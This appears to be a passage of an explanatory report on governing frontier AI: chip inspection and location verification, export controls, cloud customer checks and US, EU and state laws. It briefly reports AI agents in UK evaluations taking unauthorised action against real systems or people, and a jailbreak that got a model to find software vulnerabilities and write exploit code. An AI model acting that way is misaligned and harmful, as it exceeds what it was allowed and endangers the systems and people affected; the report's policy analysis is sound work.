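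A training run might use chips that belong to several owners, so an international agency would sample the world's chips as if they had a single owner. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. Under those assumptions, the agency would have to carry out roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, it would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The 1,000 figure is a guess, and the total leaves out the staff who would run the trusted clusters and maintain the directory.

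The calculation is simple to update because, for a year-long run, the number of annual inspections is about 2.4 times the computing capacity of all the world's chips over a year, divided by H. Shavit assumes a stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s. The table compares this with an assumed stock of 100 million, in case the real stock has grown past his figure.

| Size of run to detect (H) | Inspectors for 30 million H100s | Inspectors for 100 million H100s |
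|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,290 | 7,640 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 229 | 764 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23 | 76 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 8 |

If training compute had grown fivefold every year since GPT-4, the largest runs of 2026 would take about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Some newer models have used less compute than their predecessors, so 10^27 is a more cautious figure for a current frontier run. Even with 100 million H100s in the world, eight inspectors could do the sampling for runs of that size. But detecting every run above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would require 764 inspectors, and more each year as companies installed more chips.

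### How ready verification is

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the options for verification and tested their conclusions in interviews with 18 experts. They divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other work on a large scale, and that nobody has a large cluster the inspectors don't know about. Shavit relies on the transcript to check the declared work, tests in the trusted cluster to check compliance, random snapshots to detect other large-scale work, and the chip directory to rule out unknown clusters. Such a system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer that wanted to cheat would do so wherever detection was least likely.

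Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each, in principle, cover all four tasks. If one failed, the inspectors would still have the others.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log or certify their own work | Hackers have often broken such features, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
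| Physical sensors | Instruments measure power use, for example, while a trusted cluster repeats some of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in the answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

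The methods that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. A large project is hard to keep secret, and OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, while Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But Baker and colleagues warn that a government could restrict a secret project to a small group of carefully vetted people, and that automation may reduce how many people AI development involves.

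They expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this difficulty, because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. But each side would have to make sure that the other had not hidden a means of spying or sabotage inside them.

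Scher and Thiergart also conclude that most of the approaches they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They estimate that countries with the political will could, in less than a year, register their chips, admit inspectors to count them and install security cameras. These measures would show where the chips were, but not what they were computing.

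For that, they favour a method that does not require anyone to see a developer's code. Technicians would arrange chips in small groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers to its users, but not the much larger amounts of data the groups would need to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the cables and networking equipment. Ansari is less optimistic about such limits because new training methods need far less communication between chips. Nobody has yet worked out how slow the connections would have to be to prevent frontier training without preventing legitimate scientific computing.

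Of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's own review, physical inspection is the only means of verification in the "currently deployable" group. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. For instance, a reliable counter of operations inside each chip might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. The review's ratings come from published documents, not trials. No rival governments have yet tried a complete system on each other.

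*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a component called a "Secure Gateway Device", which would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking in a way that both sides could trust. The design is so far only schematic.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a developer could do without a power meter revealing it. They express this as a multiple of declared capacity, which is the most work of the declared type that the machine could do in the same period. In the worst case, inspectors could rule out only hidden work above 1.16 times declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others.) Under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the limit fell to 0.059 times, or about 6%. A meter alone would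 therefore be of little use. It could contribute much more in combination with other checks, but no inspector can yet fully meet the conditions required for the lower figure. The researchers also took all their measurements on one type of chip, Nvidia's A100, and do not know how the result would change for a whole data centre.

Even with a perfect check, governments would still have to decide what to do about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who found something ambiguous could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and in serious cases demand that the developer temporarily shut down a cluster. If a state had clearly broken an agreement, the other states could impose sanctions on it or stop selling it chips.

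### Older chips, small runs and scattered sites

When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design requires. Governments might be unable to modify these chips or even find them. He expected them to matter less as faster ones replaced them. But proof of training still has no working prototype, so chips sold since then have added to the number that inspectors could not check this way, though some, including the H100, have security features that engineers could build on. As long as many unmonitored chips remain, inspectors can be confident of detecting only runs too large for those chips to perform.

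Shavit designed his system to leave out small training runs. Adapting an existing model through further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it, according to Ansari, and some finished models can run on ordinary graphics cards. Governments could enforce rules at this scale only by policing what citizens do on their own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. He also sees the gap as a safeguard, because an authoritarian government could not use his system to control small-scale research. *How to Catch a GPU* also excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement.

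Developers can also train one model across many sites. This alone does not defeat Shavit's design, which samples chips rather than buildings, as long as every site uses chips in the directory. It is a bigger problem for inspectors who look for large data centres or exempt small ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips, and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, then within a decade large training runs might no longer be easy to detect.

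Chips are also becoming faster and more numerous, and algorithms more efficient, so a run that only a few companies can afford today will later be within reach of many others. Baker and colleagues therefore do not think that verification can indefinitely keep a capability from spreading. They would use it to monitor the most advanced models, so that people could understand new capabilities and use them for defense before they spread. If defenders needed more time, governments could restrict the manufacture of AI chips, though at a high cost.

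## Tracking where chips are and who rents them

Shavit's inspectors would need an international directory of chips, which does not exist yet. US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, may lead to the beginnings of one. Some buyers in other countries resell their chips into China, which officials could detect by checking where the chips are. Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad, which officials can detect only by finding out who a data centre's customers are.

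### How chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Often a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

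Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The true number could be well above or below this. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, whose combined volume sets a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, have built statistical models of the total, but nobody knows how much of the trade remains hidden. If half of it is hidden, the total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

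Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for smuggling using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips and checks on overseas buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices help only with shipments that officials already suspect.

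### Timing a signal to the chip and back

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after it is sold. In the ping-based method, a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a signal over the internet. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

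Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal travels only through fibre. The chip is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to prepare its reply. But a smuggler could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre, so only the 1,500 km limit is certain.

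The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. The method is therefore better at proving that a chip is outside a forbidden country than at finding its exact position. Singapore, for example, is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southern island province, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply within roughly one millisecond to rule out China, and the server would have to be close by.

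The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares this method with the alternatives in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers are also fairly precise, but they rely on insecure infrastructure. Timing a signal gives a much rougher location, with an error of 10 to 1,000 km, but is harder to fake.

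Smugglers could still cheat. A regulator may estimate distance from the usual delays on the internet to get a tighter limit than the speed of light gives. A smuggler could then make the chip seem closer by using dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the usual congestion, to send a faster reply. Or the smuggler could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and have another computer answer in its place. IAPS expects the method to discourage most smugglers, but technically advanced ones could still get around it.

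If a chip replies slowly or not at all, someone has to investigate, because neither proves that the chip is in China. A slow reply may be due to a congested network, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken or waiting in a warehouse.

Tracking chips' locations looks inexpensive. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A higher IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each. The top figure is roughly the price of 400 H100s. The system might also use existing servers, as a demonstration with H100 chips did.

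### How pinging compares with inspection

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report, Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five types of tracking method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pinging. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pinging met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. In a video inspection, for instance, the owner controls what the camera shows.

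They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in each scenario. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Tavenner reports that the researchers would let companies start with any method that met the four criteria.

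The ranking is fairly convincing because it held in every scenario, insofar as the model itself is right. But a ranking by cost does not show that pinging would catch most smuggled chips, and Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations. He expects it to help mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, though he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

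### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

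Huizenga's text requires a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips but leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, which could set different rules for different regions and companies. The options are:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips should be.
- Periodic statements, from a US company or another organisation that the department considers reliable, that it can account for every chip. A US company would have to show that it had kept the chips continuously under its secure control.
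- Ping-based verification through software or firmware.
- Any other method that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a country of concern.

The text does not direct the department to require any physical change to the hardware or a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

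The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

- Within 210 days, the department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
- Within 270 days, it publishes draft regulations.
- Within one year, it issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips.
- Within two years, it assesses whether stronger mechanisms are necessary. It then has up to two more years to require them, but need not do so.

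The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the longer timetable, under which stronger mechanisms might take about four years. She also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. The department could prevent this by requiring random audits when it writes the rules.

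The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It would resemble the directory in Shavit's scheme, but one government would control it and it would omit chips inside the United States. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it might later help verify an international treaty. The requirement for a security mechanism applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would largely miss chips that had already left the United States and stayed with the same owner in the same country.

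The government would need few officials to run the programme. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would add work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure excludes companies' spending on the mechanisms.

### Objections from the chip industry

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in technical discussions, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*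 (2026).

Foster's story is one side's memory of private conversations, but other evidence also suggests basic tracking is feasible. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Transformer reports that the key for proving a chip's identity is already inside Nvidia's processors, and that researchers have demonstrated pinging on H100s. None of this shows how well tracking would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

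Another objection is that the mechanism could become a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private communications. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the chip's design, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that checking a chip's location does not require a way to decrypt data. It adds that companies would hold the location records and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Its account of who holds the records fits the original bill better than Huizenga's text, which would let the government keep its own record.

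The Clipper comparison is weak for a simple ping, which doesn't give the server access to what the chip is computing. It would fit a remote kill switch better, since an attacker who gained control of the switch could disable other people's machines. IAPS does mention, as a possible later step, shutting down chips whose location regulators cannot verify.

Chip companies also worry that some foreign buyers may distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, though Transformer found in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale. Huizenga's text would let the department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. Companies could also act without a law. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

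By December 2026, the proposal was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which requires businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act.

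### What a cloud provider can see

A chip can be where its licence says and still be used by someone who could not legally buy it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping would give the same result in both cases.

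The company that rents out the chip is in a better position to tell. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that the US government require such companies to run a know-your-customer scheme, an idea borrowed from banking. The scheme would cover customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model. Providers would check these customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Regulators would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that ordinary customers stayed below it.

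Egan and Heim argue that controlling rented compute can be more precise than controlling chip sales. Blocking a sale denies the buyer all use of the chip, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and colleagues, found that information cloud providers largely already have can indicate how much compute a customer has used and what kind of work the chips were doing. Providers would not need to read the customer's code or data.

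A provider can estimate how much computation a customer could have done from the number of chips billed and the length of the rental. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed the chips could perform about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and even at a fifth of full speed they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. A customer with 1,000 H100s could not have reached that threshold in 60 days, so the provider could rule out a run of that size from the bill alone.

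The provider can judge what kind of work a customer is doing by looking at patterns of use. A large training run typically keeps many chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. When a company serves a finished model to the public, activity tends to rise and fall with the number of users. These signs are not conclusive, because scientific computing can resemble training, and a customer who knew what the provider was looking for could try to disguise the pattern.

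A report to the government could give the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, the estimated compute and the probable kind of work without disclosing the training data or the model. Like any measure of compute, it would not show whether the model was dangerous.

A customer could avoid being reported by splitting the work among several providers, none of which would see the total. A government that collected records from all of them could add up the figures if the customer used the same name each time. Front companies and customers who sublet rented chips make this harder. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to report it. Foreign providers might also attract customers by asking fewer questions, which is why both papers call for international cooperation.

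President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to propose a narrower rule requiring US cloud providers to report certain large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The US rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, a different US rule has made the export of some chips depend on who will rent them. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU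 Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

A data centre in Japan, for example, could rent its chips to a German company without triggering this requirement. Renting the same chips to a Chinese company, or to that company's Japanese subsidiary, would trigger it if the amount of compute was significant. The requirement can also apply when a data centre later changes how it uses its chips. Data centres that were providing significant compute to such companies before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those without one may "face future export restrictions".

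Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, or fewer of the newer, faster chips.

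This threshold is low for frontier training. At full speed, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than 40 years to perform 10^27. The rule will therefore affect many customers who rent too little compute to train a frontier model.

The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as a single system, to prevent operators from avoiding the threshold by dividing the work. A Chinese company could still try to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. It could also use a front company whose ownership records did not lead back to China. Sellers now have a reason to ask data centres about their customers, but the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, so some may prefer not to ask.

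Shepardson and Freifeld report that the pending defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Both measures serve a narrower purpose than the know-your-customer scheme Egan and Heim proposed, which would cover anyone who rented enough compute to train a frontier model. The November rule covers customers based on where they are headquartered, so it gives officials no information about a dangerous model that an American or European company trains in a rented data centre.

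## Reporting, licensing and government testing of developers' models

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone can infer from its chips or its spending on cloud computing. Governments have therefore looked for ways to make developers share what they know, and sometimes to make them wait for approval. These measures range in strictness from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to requiring them to get a permit before they start training.

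| Measure | What the state learns | What the state can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the developer says about its models and safety plans | Nothing directly, though it can penalise silence or false statements |
| Incident reporting | What has gone wrong, after the event | Sometimes a repetition |
| Audit | Whether the developer does what it said it would do | Nothing directly, but the findings can justify a penalty |
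| Testing before release | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Nothing, unless the developer agrees to wait or a law makes it wait |
| Permission to release | The test results, and anything else the applicant has to prove | A public launch, but not theft or use inside the company |
| Permission to train | The developer's plans and security, before the model exists | The training run itself |

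Officials can know about a danger and still be unable to act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) with no frontier developer of their own. Almost none of the official bodies that evaluate models in these jurisdictions had the power to act on their findings. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding rule that required developers to evaluate their models.

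### The 2023 white paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper to which Jeremy Howard was responding, covers most of the measures in the table. It argues that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly. It calls for governments to help develop safety standards, get enough information to see what developers are doing, and make sure that developers comply. The contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the staff were in effect helping to design rules for their own employers.

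Under the proposed standards, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards, and would let outside experts test it too. A capability would count as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little. The test results would then determine how the developer could release the model:

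- If the tests found no severe risk, the developer could release it without extra restrictions.
- If the results were inconclusive, the developer would watch for new evidence for a period such as 12 months, and would not give the weights to high-risk parties.
- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would add safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities.
- If it could not reliably prevent severe harm, it would not release the model and might delete it.

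Developers would repeat a lighter version of the tests every few months, because users keep finding ways to make a finished model do more.

The white paper describes three ways to enforce such standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, which Anderljung and colleagues thought would not be enough. A regulator could fine companies, but only after they had broken the rules. Or the government could require a licence, which would let a regulator act beforehand.

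A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a new drug needs. It would come too late if someone stole the model first, or if the developer was already using it internally. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered a second licence, to develop a model, which might require good security and a risk assessment before each training run. The United States already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

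They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. In their view, licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate. Rules written too early might become fixed before anyone understood the technology. A regulator with too little expertise might depend on the companies it oversaw, and any regulation could strengthen incumbents.

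### Reports to the US government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt mostly with reporting. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting its weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Training GPT-4 had used about a fifth as many operations as the main threshold, so the order was aimed at future models.

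The reports gave officials no power to delay a release. The reporting requirement rested on an executive order rather than a dedicated law, so it ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later ask it to restrict or withdraw the model and can fine it for refusing.

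Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also protects employees who report dangers.

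New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with the same level of revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Law | Training compute | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
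|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The penalties differ more than the duties. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the largest European fine would be $300 million, or 3% of revenue, while a $1 million state fine would be 0.01%. A company that size would probably worry more about the publicity, or lawsuits that cite its broken promises, than about the state's fine.

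The audits in Illinois are useful because a published framework shows only what a company intends to do. How much they reveal will depend on the auditors. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow audit can create false confidence, and said that testers need expertise, time and access to the model under realistic conditions.

Incident reporting also has gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Near misses can be informative. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times across ten evaluation runs.

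Researchers disagree about how far the European rules will affect models used elsewhere. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to Europeans, which costs little. Schwab and colleagues also report the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so developers who signed the code might follow it worldwide.

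The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to discourage state regulation of AI and called for a federal law to override it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so Congress would have to act.

### The order of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have let a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate their models since 2024. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The agreements were public and voluntary.

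In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and offered it first to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House then drafted an executive order on such models. It cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly because technology leaders had called to object. They feared, among other things, that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

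The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help officials choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

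This benchmark has an advantage over compute thresholds because it measures a dangerous ability directly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls it a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, and says a compulsory system would need something like it. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be harmless by that measure and still help someone make a biological weapon.

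A week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. The testing itself continued.

### How the government took two models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

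The order relied on export controls, the same kind of law that restricts sales of chips to China. US rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when the foreigner is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

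According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government did not publish its reasons, and the letter to the company gave no details of the danger. Most of what is publicly known about the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They reportedly got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

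Anthropic said it then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, Fable 5 had not made anyone more dangerous, and under the 2023 white paper's standard, the capability would not have been a reason to hold the model back. A cautious official might answer that one successful jailbreak makes others more likely, and that nobody could be sure after three days what else Fable 5 would do.

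On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, although Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

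By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give officials early access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much difference the order made.

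The order took effect within hours only because Anthropic had kept the weights of both models private.

### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody outside could read

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public in late June. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a preview for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release but objected to making it permanent, saying it would keep the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. The administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July.

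Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, the non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued for the documents (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026) found that they revealed very little. In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

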